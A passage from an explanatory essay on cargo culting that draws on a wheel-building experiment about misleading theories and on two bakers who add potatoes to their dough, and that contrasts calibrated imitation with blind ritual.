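On the last wheel, people who had read about the top and right weights earned about as much as the controls, which surprised the researchers. They did no better because they were more likely to build lopsided wheels that didn't complete even one turn. People with the correct theory, or the one about keeping weights close to the axle, earned roughly €0.90 more than the controls, out of a possible €9.

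Five trials are few for a wheel with so many possible arrangements, and 28 of the 40 people did drop the misleading theory. The participants also worked alone. With more time or someone to discuss the theory with, more of them might have rejected it. On the other hand, they knew exactly how fast each wheel had gone. Derex and colleagues think bad theories would last even longer when results are noisier, as they are for most real technologies. They mention early jet engines, in which the blades were fixed too close to the hot gas. The disc holding the blades overheated and had to be made of heavy, expensive steel, and engineers took almost ten years to move the fixing point further away.

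### Two bakers who add potatoes

A year later, the new baker still puts potatoes in her dough, and so does the man who runs the shop across the road. Neither can say what the potatoes do for the bread. A customer watching them on an ordinary morning couldn't tell that she is betting on the practice while he is cargo culting.

| | The new baker | The man across the road |
|---|---|---|
| What they expect | About a 65% chance that potatoes keep the bread fresh for longer | Fresh bread, if he does everything properly |
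| What they record | All ten comparisons, including the ones the potatoes lost | The loaves that stayed fresh |
| What they would give up | Any step that makes no difference, or the potatoes | Nothing |
| What they would pay | Up to 6.5 hours a week | Whatever it takes |

Her limit is 6.5 hours a week because she thinks the potatoes have a 65% chance of saving 10. If potatoes became scarce and she had to spend 8 hours a week finding them, she would stop using them, though she would still think they probably work. He would keep looking for potatoes. When a batch goes stale, he blames the flour or his own mashing, and he has added two more steps since the spring. She would count a stale batch as evidence against the potatoes, though one batch wouldn't change her mind.

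His bread may be just as good as hers, because what anyone believes about the potatoes doesn't affect whether they work. He is worse off only when something goes wrong or a cheaper method comes along.

The easiest way to tell a cargo culter from a reasonable imitator is to ask what would make them stop. A cargo culter may have a sensible answer ready, so it also helps to ask what practice he last tried and gave up. A lack of written records is much weaker evidence, since plenty of reasonable people keep none for a habit that takes two seconds. An employee who adds potatoes because her boss insists may be reasonable too, because she is judging what is good for her job rather than whether the potatoes work.

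People can also move from one column to the other. If the new baker changes her flour, hires new staff and buys a cooler bread store, she can no longer learn much from her ten comparisons about the bread she sells. If she kept mashing potatoes for another 20 years because of those results, she would end up doing the same as the man across the road.
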